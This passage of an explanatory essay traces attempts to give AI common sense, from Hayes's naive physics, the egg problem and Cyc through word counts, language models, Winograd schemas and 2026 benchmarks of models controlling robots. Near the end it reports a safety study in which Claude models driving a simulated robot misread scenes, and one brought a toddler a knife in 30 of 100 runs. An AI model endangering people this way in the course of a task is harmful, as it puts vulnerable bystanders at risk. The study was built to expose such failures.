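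Hayes himself worked on liquids, which are awkward because most axioms about an object assume that it remains one object. The coffee in a pot becomes several bodies of liquid when someone fills several cups, and one body again when someone tips the leftovers into the sink. To handle this, Hayes reasoned about "histories", regions of space over a stretch of time, such as the coffee's stay in the pot or its fall into a cup. He could then derive that if water keeps running into a bath with no outlet, the bath will eventually overflow. The drawback, as Davis notes in his 2017 survey, is that this method needs further axioms guaranteeing that all the necessary histories exist.

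Many researchers cited the manifesto, but few followed it. Most went on building programs for restricted subjects, although Hayes had wanted to postpone programs until the theory was largely complete. Those who did write theories usually worked on "microworlds", each covering a small range of physical events. Murray Shanahan complained in *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning* that most logic-based research produced new logics and studied their properties, but made little effort to use them to formalise common sense. Even McCarthy and Lifschitz (1989), in *Proposal for Research in the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, asked for $1,642,802 over three years just to lay the "scientific foundations" of a commonsense database. Nobody carried out Hayes's plan, so the lack of a finished naive physics is weaker evidence for the doubt about scale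 than it appears.

### Cracking an egg

In 1997 Davis proposed a test of moderate size. A cook taps a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, which cracks the shell. She holds the egg over the bowl and pulls the halves apart, and the contents fall in with the yolk unbroken. The task is to write axioms that imply this outcome and still give sensible answers when the details change, for example if the bowl is made of paper or soft clay, or is upside down, or if the cook taps very slowly or tries the procedure with a hard-boiled egg, a coconut or an M&M.

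Miller and Morgenstern published the egg problem and others like it in *Problem Page*. They asked that a solution handle a wide range of variations and contain core theories that could be reused for other problems. They also advised readers to be suspicious of any solution that came easily.

A simplified axiom shows why the variations matter. Let e be an egg and b a bowl:

(raw(e) ∧ rigid(b) ∧ holds(whole(e), s)) → holds(cracked(e), result(tap(e, b), s))

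If a raw egg is whole and the bowl is rigid, the egg is cracked after the cook taps it on the bowl. Suppose the machine also assumes, by the law of inertia, that everything else stays as it was. It then gives these answers:

| Variation | What people expect | What the machine concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Paper bowl | The bowl gives way and the egg stays whole | The egg stays whole, but so does the bowl's shape |
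| Hard-boiled egg | The shell cracks | The shell stays whole |
| Very slow tap | The shell stays whole | The shell cracks |
| Upside-down bowl | The shell cracks and the contents run down the outside | The shell cracks, but nothing follows about where the contents go |

The answer about the hard-boiled egg is wrong because "raw" is a poor choice of predicate. The shell cracks because it is brittle, and the contents pour because they are liquid. If the builder states these as separate facts, the axiom about shells also works for hard-boiled eggs. But it now applies to the M&M too, so the builder has to account for size and force. Each repair is easy to state, but finding one that won't cause problems elsewhere takes thought.

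Vladimir Lifschitz, Leora Morgenstern and Shanahan published full solutions between 1998 and 2004. Morgenstern described hers as "mid-sized", and her paper is about fifty pages long. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, the three solutions are more alike than different. All treat the task as a planning problem, use the situation calculus or the event calculus, and put geometry and materials into separate modules. Each proves that the plan works in the standard case. Each author designed the axioms to allow for variations and considered some of them, but none dealt with the whole list. It is unclear whether anyone ran the axioms on a computer.

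Hedblom (2019) objects that such axiomatisations are long and complex and have little to do with how people think. McCarthy could accept that, since he wanted a machine to reach the right conclusions by any route. A more troubling objection is that simulation may be an easier route. Johnston and Williams (2007), in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, modelled an eggshell as 60 small masses and 90 links that snap when stretched too far. Their program applied rules for gravity, momentum and the stiffness of the links, moment by moment. When the simulated egg fell on a table, a crack spread along the shell, although nobody had written an axiom about cracks. The same rules would work for a ceramic bowl with a different shape and stiffness.

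Simulation works less well when information is missing. Davis gives the example of a closed can half full of sand. If you shake it, the sand stays inside, and a logical theory of containers can prove this in a few steps. A simulation needs a starting position for every grain and has to follow every collision. Johnston and Williams sensibly intended their simulator as one component of a larger system.

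The egg problem supports the doubt about scale, because three experienced logicians each wrote a substantial paper on one step in a recipe and still left some of the variations open. Davis thought that very few problems on the page could be solved without considerable simplification, but that one about a surprise present could be. In it, Alice and Bob plan a gift for their sister Carol, and the plan should fail if she is in the room or if they wait until after her birthday. Davis added that a theory would be defective if it implied that nothing else happened in the two weeks of the story, or that Carol knew nothing. A machine that assumes as little as possible beyond the stated facts can easily draw both conclusions.

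### Cyc

Douglas Lenat tried to cover all of common sense at once. He started the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and moved it into its own company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. His staff wrote sentences by hand in a logical language, concentrating on what encyclopedia writers leave out because they assume every reader knows it.

| Date | Rules and other assertions | Effort |
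|---|---|---|
| 1986, Lenat's forecast for the whole task | 250,000 | 350 person-years |
| 1995 | about 1 million | about 100 person-years |
| 2017 | about 24.5 million | over 1,000 person-years |
| 2025, a critic's estimate | about 30 million | about 2,000 person-years and $200 million |

By 1995 Cyc was still unfinished, with four times as many assertions as Lenat had forecast for the finished system. The last row shows 120 times the forecast number of assertions and nearly six times the forecast effort. Assertion counts are a poor measure of common sense, because one general rule can be worth thousands of particular facts. Even so, the size of the error shows that Lenat did not know how large the task was.

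A single consistent store proved impractical at this size, so Cyc's builders divided it into "microtheories", which are contexts much like McCarthy's. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc, wrote his 1991 Stanford thesis about them. "There are no vampires" can be true in the microtheory of the real world while "Dracula is a vampire" is true in the microtheory of Bram Stoker's novel, without contradiction. A specialised microtheory inherits sentences from more general ones, so the builders do not have to repeat for the novel that people have two legs. In 1998 Lenat proposed twelve dimensions for placing a context, including its time, place, culture and topic. Microtheories limit the damage a contradiction can do, but the system still has to determine which ones apply to a given question.

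In Lenat's favourite demonstrations, Cyc found pictures from their captions. When asked for a strong and daring person, it found a photograph of a man climbing a rock face. The caption used neither adjective, but Cyc had rules connecting climbing with strength and danger. Cyc's best-documented practical use was at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, where it turned medical researchers' questions in English into searches of patient records. In 2010 Lenat and his colleagues reported that they had needed to enlarge the knowledge base by only about 2 per cent to do this.

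That figure is the best evidence from Cyc against the doubt about scale, because a fair test of a commonsense database is whether it needs only a modest addition to cover a new subject. But two per cent of several million sentences is still a lot of work, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the other 98 per cent the hospital's system used, because Cycorp kept most of Cyc private. In 2017 it also withdrew OpenCyc, the free version of part of Cyc.

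In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the case for Cyc again in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They listed sixteen things a trustworthy system should be able to do, such as explain its reasoning and give the source of each fact it used. They argued that the language models of the time produced plausible answers that were not always correct, whereas Cyc could show every step of its reasoning. They also admitted that a general-purpose program reasons far too slowly in a logic that can express whatever people can say in English. Cyc avoided this problem by using more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules. Lenat and Marcus recommended combining language models with systems like Cyc.

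Cyc therefore belongs to two of McCarthy's levels. Its sentences are general, as level four requires, but special-purpose procedures do much of the reasoning, as in the level-two programs he wanted to move beyond. This is a reasonable design, and it suggests that reasoning with the sentences was a large task, as well as writing them down.

Lenat died in August 2023, a few weeks after the paper appeared. Cycorp continued to sell software based on Cyc, but the system never knew enough to learn most of the rest by reading, as he had hoped in the 1980s that it would. Yuxi Liu judged in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the source of the table's last row, that the project had failed. That is fair by Lenat's own standard, but it is less clear what the failure proves about other attempts, since Cyc was one design under one leader and outsiders could seldom test it.

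### What Davis found covered in 2017

Davis organised his survey of logical formalisations around two short texts. One describes the 1911 theft of the *Mona Lisa*, and the other, from a biology textbook, explains how a species can divide in two. He asked what a program would have to know to answer simple questions about each text.

| Subject | State of the logical theories in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Time | Close to solved |
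| Space, physical objects, other people's minds | Considerable work, with much unknown |
| Living things, social institutions, facts about language | Little known |

The second text mentions a lake whose water level falls, leaving two smaller lakes with fish in each. Readers see at once that fish from different lakes can no longer meet. Davis derived this from eight premises and a theory of space and continuous movement. He assumed, among other things, that different lakes occupy separate regions, that a fish is always inside some lake, and that fish and lakes move continuously. To get from one lake to the other, a fish would have to pass through somewhere outside any lake, which the premises rule out.

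Davis called the premise that fish are always in a lake "something of a cheat", because a fish can leave the water, though it will soon die. The proof also covers only the original fish, while the textbook passage is about generations of them. He estimated that an adequate proof of this step, which the textbook leaves to the reader, would be four or five times as long.

Theories of physical objects had produced some neat proofs. One shows that a blade that starts outside an object cannot carve a purely internal hollow in it. Another shows that you can move a collection of small objects by loading them into an open box and carrying it upright. But Davis found this literature small and unsystematic, and he had written a significant part of it himself.

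His account of other people's minds describes a problem that more effort may not solve. To predict what people will do, a machine needs to know which consequences of their beliefs they will notice. It can predict almost nothing if it assumes they notice none, and assuming they notice all of them credits them with a power no reasoner can have. If it assumes they notice only some, it must also assume they miss an obvious step somewhere, since any long proof consists of small obvious steps, and logic does not determine which step they miss.

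Davis also reported that in 2017 practical systems for search, translation and vision made little or no use of commonsense reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a formalisation of common sense is so far off that nobody can estimate when it might be complete, if it can be achieved at all. But it also says that a sustained cooperative effort began to emerge only around 2001.

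### McDermott's change of mind

Drew McDermott, who had helped discover the problem of the gun that unloads itself, had been one of the leading advocates of logic in AI. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), he argued that Hayes's project was progressing slowly because its plan was flawed. Hayes wanted to write down knowledge before anyone wrote programs to use it. Without a program, the only way to check a set of axioms is to see what follows from them, and the only well-understood account of what follows is deduction. The plan therefore makes sense only if a large part of everyday reasoning is deductive, or nearly so, and McDermott thought it was not.

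Suppose you see puddles all over the street and conclude that it has rained. Your conclusion does not follow logically from the puddles, since a water main may have burst. You chose the best explanation, and logic alone does not tell you which explanation is best. Davis's survey supports McDermott on this point. It lists fourteen kinds of plausible but uncertain inference, including judging by what is typical, combining what two friends tell you, and assuming that you would have heard about something if it were true. Davis adds that no established theory explains how they are related.

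A defender of logic can turn the inference about rain into a deduction by adding the premise that if there are puddles all over the street and nothing is abnormal, it has rained. Circumscription then supplies the assumption that nothing is abnormal. This works for a single case, but whoever wrote the premise had already decided that rain was the best explanation. If people regularly reach good explanations that nobody has prepared for them, the added premise does not account for how they do it.

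Davis suggests a better defence, which is to claim less for logic. The strongest claim is that a machine should reason by proving theorems from stored sentences. A weaker one is that the machine should use the same concepts as the logical theory. The weakest is that the theory describes what the machine knows, however the machine works internally. For example, a program that calculates a planet's path contains no axioms about real numbers, but mathematicians can use those axioms to show that its answers are right. In his 1998 article, Davis argues that Hayes intended only the weakest claim, and that critics who pictured a theorem prover working through the axioms had misread him.

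This defence works better for Hayes than for McCarthy. McCarthy's advice taker was supposed to draw new conclusions from any sentence people gave it, so it needed a method of reasoning as well as a correct description of what it knew. McDermott's argument is therefore good evidence for the doubt about inference, but it does not support the doubt about statement, since he did not need to deny that people could write the facts down.

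His argument did not cause the decline of logic in AI either, according to Davis, who attributes the decline entirely to the success of machine learning from large collections of text and other data. Neither McDermott nor Minsky foresaw or welcomed that success. Eugene Charniak, the author of the story Dreyfus used about Janet and the kite, was among those who switched to statistical methods.

### Putnam's open-ended list

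In "Much Ado About Not Very Much", the American philosopher Hilary Putnam considered the proposal to give a machine all the information that a sensible adult relies on when judging evidence, including what the adult never puts into words. The essay appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of *Daedalus*. Putnam expected the task to take generations of researchers, and thought the amount of information probably made it impossible. Even if they succeeded, he wrote, the result might be only a gigantic expert system. He thought it would probably lack imagination too, because people often make progress by giving up something they had taken for granted.

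He also worried that there might be no general principle of intelligence to discover. Evolution works like a tinkerer, adding one device to another. If the mind is a large collection of such devices, AI researchers could imitate them one at a time without ever knowing how many were left.

The amount of information is the weakest part of this argument. Davis defines commonsense knowledge as roughly what a typical seven-year-old knows. A child who learned one new fact every ten seconds, for twelve hours a day, would know about 11 million facts by age seven. Cyc has more assertions than that. The comparison is crude, since some of what children know may be innate and much of it may not consist of separate facts. But it suggests that the number of sentences was less of a problem for Cyc than identifying which ones were missing and finding the right ones when they were needed.

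Putnam's point about imagination is harder to answer. A machine can drop an assumption when it meets an exception, but only if someone wrote the assumption as a default. McCarthy wanted machines that could step outside a context and question its unstated assumptions, but he had not shown how to build one. The worry about tinkering and the opposite hope, that a few general theories will cover most cases, are both conjectures. Work on the egg problem gives some support to each, because the solutions could reuse modules for geometry and materials but did not handle every variation.

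### Does slow progress show that something cannot be stated?

A long list of unfinished work doesn't show that any item on it is impossible. To support the doubt about statement, the record would have to include something that people plainly know but that capable researchers have repeatedly failed to express. Pouring once looked like an example, because Johnston and Williams report that Morgenstern, in her work on the egg, found it difficult to describe in logic how a liquid moves from a shell to a bowl. Nine years after her paper, Davis (2010), in *Pouring Liquids*, gave a first-order theory from which one can prove that someone can pour a liquid from one container into another, given only rough information about their shapes and movements. The theory doesn't predict the liquid's exact path, which people can't predict either.

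The subjects at the bottom of Davis's table are weaker evidence, because researchers had hardly tried them. Slow progress there is evidence of neglect, and perhaps of difficulty, but not that the facts can't be stated. Overall, the record gives fairly strong support to the objection that there is too much common sense to write down, but hardly any to the objection that it can't be put into sentences.

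The egg problem does not test one form of the doubt that common sense can be stated. It requires only predictions of what will happen, so a program could answer every one of its variations and still be unable to crack an egg. A programmer can write an axiom that a moderate tap cracks an egg, but the axiom does not give a machine the cook's feel for how hard a moderate tap is. Shanahan touched on this when he asked how a robot's interaction with the world might connect the symbols in his axioms to real eggs and bowls.

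## Can common sense be learned from the way words are used?

Cyc's staff had to notice each piece of common sense before they could write it down. Other researchers skip this step and look for common sense in texts that people wrote for other purposes. Margaret Masterman, a Cambridge philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein, was among the first to try this with machines.

In 1933–34 Wittgenstein dictated the notes that became the *Blue Book* to a few students. Penco counts five, including Masterman, while Sowa counts six in his review of her collected papers, *Language, Cohesion and Form*. In *Fictitious Sentences in Language*, Masterman (1959) recalled that Wittgenstein had expelled her from his class for "not understanding anything". She dated this to early 1933, before the *Blue Book* course began, so she may have misremembered the year. In the mid-1950s she founded the Cambridge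 Language Research Unit, which worked on machine translation and finding documents in libraries.

### Roget's thesaurus as a translator

A translating machine has to choose between the senses of words like "plant", which can mean a daisy or a factory. Masterman's group used Roget's *Thesaurus*, which sorts words by subject under numbered headings. *The Thesaurus in Syntax and Semantics* (Masterman, 1957) works through the phrase "flowering plant". "Plant" appears under 184 (place), 367 (vegetable), 545 (trick), 633 (tools) and several other headings. "Flowering" appears under 161 (produce), 367 (vegetable), 845 (beauty) and others. Only 367 is on both lists, so the machine takes "plant" in its vegetable sense without needing a definition of a plant.

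The machine then looks for words that the selected headings have in common, and uses them to improve the translation. In tests on Italian, the method changed the clumsy phrase "forest and fruit-bearing essences" to "forest and fruit-bearing examples". It also changed the correct phrase "particularly interesting" to "What's the matter?"

Masterman, as quoted by Penco, thought formal logic "is not and cannot be directly relevant" to the study of patterns of meaning. Logic is about which sentences one can derive from others, whereas she wanted to know how speakers tell one use of a word from another. She credited Wittgenstein with the insight that the basic unit of language is the context of a word, rather than the word or the sentence. She wrote that nobody can define such contexts, but people can distinguish them by analogy. But she did urge Wittgenstein's followers to build collections of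 concepts and transform them mathematically.

She was right that logic does not choose between senses of a word. In McCarthy's proof about the sterile can, somebody has already decided what "hot" means. But the thesaurus cannot replace the proof. Heading 367 connects "plant" with "flowering" but does not imply that a plant without water will die. The machine also depended on a classification that Peter Roget had made by hand.

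Two of Masterman's colleagues, Roger Needham and Karen Spärck Jones, looked for ways to get the classes from data. *The Analogy between Mechanical Translation and Library Retrieval*, which they wrote with Masterman, treated translating a text and searching a library as related problems, since a reader who asks for "aeroplanes" should also find books about "aircraft". Needham developed a theory of "clumps", groups whose members have stronger connections to one another than to anything outside. A program comparing descriptions of games might connect patience with poker through the word "cards", poker with chess through "opponent", and chess with draughts through "board". All four games can belong to one clump even though no word appears in every description.

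Penco describes this as a version of family resemblance. It improves on Minsky's frames in one respect, because a new game can join the clump through connections that nobody provided a slot for. But someone still has to decide what the program should count and how strong a connection has to be.

### Counting a word's neighbours

The distributional method applies the same idea to a whole vocabulary. It represents a word's meaning by the company the word keeps, to borrow a phrase from the British linguist J. R. Firth. A program goes through a large body of text and counts how often each word occurs near each other word. These are invented counts for four nouns and three verbs:

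| | cracked | boiled | threw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| egg | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| potato | 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| vase | 35 | 0 | 15 | 50 |
| ball | 5 | 0 | 145 | 150 |
| **Total** | 80 | 140 | 180 | 400 |

Raw counts are misleading, because a frequent word appears often near almost every other word. "Egg" appears near "cracked" more often than "vase" does, but only because the text mentions eggs twice as often as vases. A standard score called pointwise mutual information corrects for this by comparing the actual count with the count expected if the two words were unrelated.

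"Egg" accounts for 100 of the 400 pairs and "cracked" for 80, so the expected count is 100 × 80 ÷ 400 = 20. The actual count is 40, so the score is log₂(40 ÷ 20) = 1. For "vase" the expected count is 10 and the actual count is 35, which gives a score of about 1.8. For "ball" the expected count is 30 and the actual count is 5, which gives about −2.6. By this measure "vase" is the word most closely associated with "cracked", followed by "egg", while "ball" appears with it less often than expected. A program that compares whole rows will also find that eggs resemble potatoes in one way and vases in another, although nobody has entered the facts that eggs are edible and fragile.

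Such counts cannot distinguish "the egg cracked the bowl" from "the bowl cracked the egg", because both sentences contain the same words. They also reflect what people write about, which often differs from what usually happens. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme showed in 2013 that a large body of text mentions people being murdered far more often than people blinking. For much the same reason, Lenat had his staff write down what encyclopedias leave out.

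### Predicting the next word

Language models, which are systems that learn to predict text, deal better with both weaknesses. Take the sentence "Anna dropped the egg on the kitchen floor and went to fetch a cloth." In training, the model receives the words up to "a" and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Real models work with pieces of words, but this example uses whole words for simplicity.) The model's penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to "cloth", which is about 6.6 for a probability of 0.01 and 2 for a probability of 0.25. The training program then makes small changes to the numbers inside the model, of which there may be billions, to reduce the penalty. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

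The sentence about Anna does not mention that the egg broke, that its contents ran over the floor, or that people wipe up spills. But a model whose internal numbers reflect these facts in some way will give "cloth" a higher probability than a model that treats an egg like a ball would. Training therefore favours models that have picked up what the writer left out because every reader knows it. The model also receives the words in order, so it can treat an egg that cracks a bowl differently from a bowl that cracks an egg.

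This is a strong reply to the doubt about scale, because a model can learn the certainties in Anna's kitchen without anyone having to notice them first. People take it for granted that eggs break, and the model learns from the recipes, complaints and jokes they write, which would make no sense if eggs didn't break.

Training favours such knowledge but doesn't guarantee it. A model could do well on this sentence just by learning that "cloth" often follows "kitchen floor". That shortcut would fail if Anna dropped a spoon. Shortcuts lead to more errors when the training text is varied, but only tests can show how far a particular model depends on them. Developers now also train their models to follow instructions and solve problems, so recent models' abilities do not come from predicting text alone.

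### Between axioms and text

Some researchers took a middle course, collecting explicit statements without trying to make them as exact as axioms. ConceptNet grew out of an MIT project that began asking volunteers on the web for everyday facts in 1999. It stores them as labelled links between words or phrases, such as a "used for" link from "egg" to "baking". By 2017 it had about 21 million links, many of which came from dictionaries and other existing collections.

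ATOMIC, which Maarten Sap and colleagues published in 2019, contains about 877,000 if-then statements, mainly about people and events, from paid online workers. One is that if X compliments Y, Y will probably return the compliment.

These collections resemble logical sentences but support much less reasoning. The link from "egg" to "baking" does not show whether it holds for all eggs or most eggs, and no rule determines when a program should withdraw it. The collections also cover only what somebody has thought to enter. Antoine Bosselut and colleagues tried to fix this second problem in 2019 with COMET, a language model further trained on both collections. Given an event that is in neither, COMET generates a probable cause or consequence. Human judges accepted 77.5 per cent of its top suggestions in the style of ATOMIC and 91.7 per cent in the style of ConceptNet.

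COMET is modest evidence that common sense can be stated, because it turned some of what a model had learned from text into short English sentences that people recognised as true. But it produced the sentences one at a time and some were false, so a program that chained several together would soon go wrong. If each of five steps had a 77.5 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would be right only about 28 per cent of the time.

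### The box in the pen

Choosing the right sense of a word often requires a fact that the sentence doesn't contain, so it is a good test of whether a machine has common sense. The best-known example is from Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." As in Dreyfus's later example of the book in the pen, readers rely on the usual sizes of things to see that "pen" means a playpen. Bar-Hillel, who had already criticised McCarthy's advice taker, claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

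Bar-Hillel considered two remedies. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had suggested that a machine could work out the sense of a word from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for an intelligent reader. The other remedy was to give the machine an encyclopedia. He called this idea "utterly chimerical" because people know infinitely many facts. For example, someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

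The example of the chairs is a poor argument, since a machine that can do arithmetic does not have to store these facts. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make such inferences, but he objected that nobody had seriously proposed how to get a machine to make them when a person would, which is the problem of relevance again.

He had a better argument against the thesaurus method. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, so a program that compares only headings will choose the same sense of "pen" in both. The counts for the egg and the bowl have the same fault.

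Masterman's 1959 paper, a reply to an earlier version of this argument, advised turning the machine "not into a mathematician, but into a sociologist". She reported that English speakers did not understand Bar-Hillel's test sentences when they heard them, and argued that a fair counterexample should come from a real text, with at least a page of context. She thought people introduce an unusual sentence by surrounding it with familiar ones. To illustrate this, she wrote a comic lecture by a child psychiatrist, in which a mother puts John's box in his playpen and John then fills the pen with inkstands and cushions. A program that counted frequent words and phrases would find "play-pen" and "in the pen", and could then use one sense of "pen" throughout.

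Her example does not answer Bar-Hillel's, because the word "play-pen" occurs in her passage and not in his. He was right that his short paragraph doesn't contain enough information, but he assumed that the missing fact about sizes would have to come from something like an encyclopedia. It can also come from the way people write about boxes and pens in millions of other texts. In that sense Masterman was right to look to usage, although she looked at too little of it. Current language models handle the sentence easily, but it is no longer a fair test because their training data probably includes much of the discussion about it.

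### Pairs that turn on one word

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a logician at the University of Toronto, proposed a more systematic test, which he developed with Davis and Morgenstern. He called its questions Winograd schemas, after an example of Terry Winograd's. One of them is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." A person knows that "it" refers to the trophy, and that it would refer to the suitcase if the last word were "small".

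The questions must be easy for people, and the answers must not be obvious from which words usually occur together. The pairs help with the second requirement because the two versions contain almost the same words, so a program that always connects "it" with the same noun gets exactly one of them right.

In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, two researchers at Google, described a simple way for a language model to answer. The program replaces "it" with each noun in turn and asks the model how probable each completed sentence is. These probabilities are invented:

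| Ending | Probability of the noun | Probability of "is too big" after that noun | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| because the trophy is too big | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0012 |
| because the suitcase is too big | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0020 |

The beginning of the sentence is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If the program compares the products, it wrongly chooses the suitcase, only because "suitcase" was the more likely noun at that point. If it compares only the probabilities of the words after the noun, it chooses the trophy, since 0.03 is greater than 0.02. Trinh and Le found that the second comparison generally worked better. Neither comparison uses a rule about sizes or containers.

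Scores rose from slightly above chance to almost the human level in about four years:

| Year | System | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best entry in a public competition | 58% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's combination of 14 language models | 64% |
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 71% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, after training on similar problems | 90% |
| 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3, without such training | 88% |
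| | People | 92% |

The first row comes from a separate set of 60 questions. Guessing would have scored about 45 per cent on that set, because some questions had more than two possible answers. The other systems answered a standard set of 273. In 2022 Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, reviewed the results in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

### What did the scores measure?

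Researchers disagreed about whether these systems were using common sense. Some schemas were easier than Levesque had intended. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can choose the roof just because people often write about repairing roofs. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 questions of this kind among the 273. Trinh and Le's system got 84 per cent of them right and 61 per cent of the rest. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent on both groups. Such associations therefore explained only a small part of the system's advantage over guessing.

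Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues responded with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 new problems. They used a program to remove problems that a simple classifier could solve from word associations. The best model in 2019 scored 79 per cent on the remaining problems, and people scored 94 per cent. RoBERTa reached 90 per cent on Levesque's questions only after training on WinoGrande, so a critic could say it had learned to handle only one kind of puzzle.

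GPT-3 had no such training, but it might have memorised the answers, because the schemas had been on the web for years. OpenAI found that 132 of them appeared in some form in the model's training text. GPT-3's score was only 2.6 per cent lower on the questions that showed no sign of overlap.

The easy associations that Trichelair found therefore account for little of the 2018 score, and neither they nor memory explains much of GPT-3's. Kocijan and his colleagues still did not conclude that the models had common sense. They treated the schemas as a proxy for a much larger ability, which a model could lack even if it did well on them. This is reasonable, since choosing between two nouns uses only a small part of what people know. But Bar-Hillel's claim about imaginable programs still fails, because a procedure that compares probabilities reliably picks out the trophy, and whatever the model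 has learned about sizes came from text. This does not settle whether such a model means anything by its answers.

### Everyday questions in late 2026

On written questions, the best models now do about as well as ordinary people. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations, and misleading wording. Its makers designed it so that people with a high-school education would beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9 per cent. The makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model they tested. The gap is about four questions, and nine people are too few to measure the human average that precisely.

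Average scores can hide occasional failures on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google researchers built to find these failures. It has 544 prompts, some with pictures. Each had to be simple for a person, and a leading model's failure on it had to be surprising. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

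The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and related questions, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. The best of them, which Faisal identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent. Some of this fall is expected when several answers must all be right. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with random mistakes, will get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴).

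The kind of mistake matters more for the dispute about common sense. Across the 18 models that the Google researchers tested, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved seeing. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. A wrong count does not show that the model lacks knowledge of mugs or steam. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Most of the remaining errors are therefore weak evidence about commonsense knowledge, though they matter to anyone who relies on a model to look at a room and decide what to do.

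### Toy pianos and dishwashers

Many of the hardest cases for logical AI were physical skills, such as skiing or cracking an egg. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published in November 2026 by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports a test of language models on ten physical tasks. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

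GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The results varied greatly from task to task:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Walk to a goal without disturbing a package | Every model succeeded every time |
| Play a given melody on a toy piano | Most models succeeded in most attempts, and Astra in all ten |
| Add a number on an abacus | Astra succeeded in all ten attempts |
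| Fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor | Astra succeeded in all ten attempts |
| Put a dish in a dishwasher rack | Five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts by all the models |
| Put the laundry in a washing machine | No model finished with a single item in the machine |

The design of the experiment is relevant to the doubt that know-how can be stated, because after practice each model kept only the notes and program code it had written. It began every scored attempt with a copy of those files, so what it had learned in practice about fitting the part onto the cart could help only if it had been written down. The files may not have contained the whole skill, since the model could also draw on its original training. Still, the result is better evidence than a philosopher's example that people can overestimate how much of a manual skill cannot be written down. Practice and notes were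 not enough for the laundry task, however.

Success also depends on how much of the movement another system handles. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found in a 2026 study that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. They could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. Such a controller fills the kind of gap that McCarthy left in his theory of skiing, but without expressing the skill in statements.

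In other cases, adding one instruction was enough to correct the failure. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) described an October 2026 test called RoboColiseum, in which a model recognised a cooking pot but made the robot grip it awkwardly. When the testers added an instruction to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands. Wallstreetcn concluded that such models lack physical common sense. The model could very likely have said what pot handles are for, so it probably had the fact but failed to apply it. Bar-Hillel and Fodor raised this difficulty about stored facts, and it seems to affect learned knowledge too.

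*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap, with higher stakes, in five Claude models. It tested them on six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then through a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always chose sensibly. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood what was around them, and Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the figure does not predict how often this would happen in a real home. The results do show that a model can choose sensibly when a situation is described in writing and still fail to recognise the same situation through a camera.

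These results may soon be out of date. Playground has followed five robot tests since January 2025. According to its report *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent over a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. General language models now hold the first two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of systems built specifically for robots, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. The roboticist Benjie Holson believed that home robots were 15 years away when he set household challenges for humanoid robots, including frying an egg, but robots were folding laundry within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

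## Does the success of language models settle the dispute?

Language models now answer everyday questions about as well as ordinary people, although nobody gave them axioms about eggs or suitcases. This is evidence for the philosophers who doubted logical AI, but it supports some of their doubts much better than others.

### The case for the doubters

Wittgenstein thought that people learn a word like "game" from examples and practice, and can use it well without a definition. Language models seem to support his view. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) observes that people now ask AI systems to use language without rules. Cyc's staff wrote sentences by hand for decades without achieving what developers later achieved by training models on other people's writing. If common sense were a theory, the people trying to write it down should arguably have got further.

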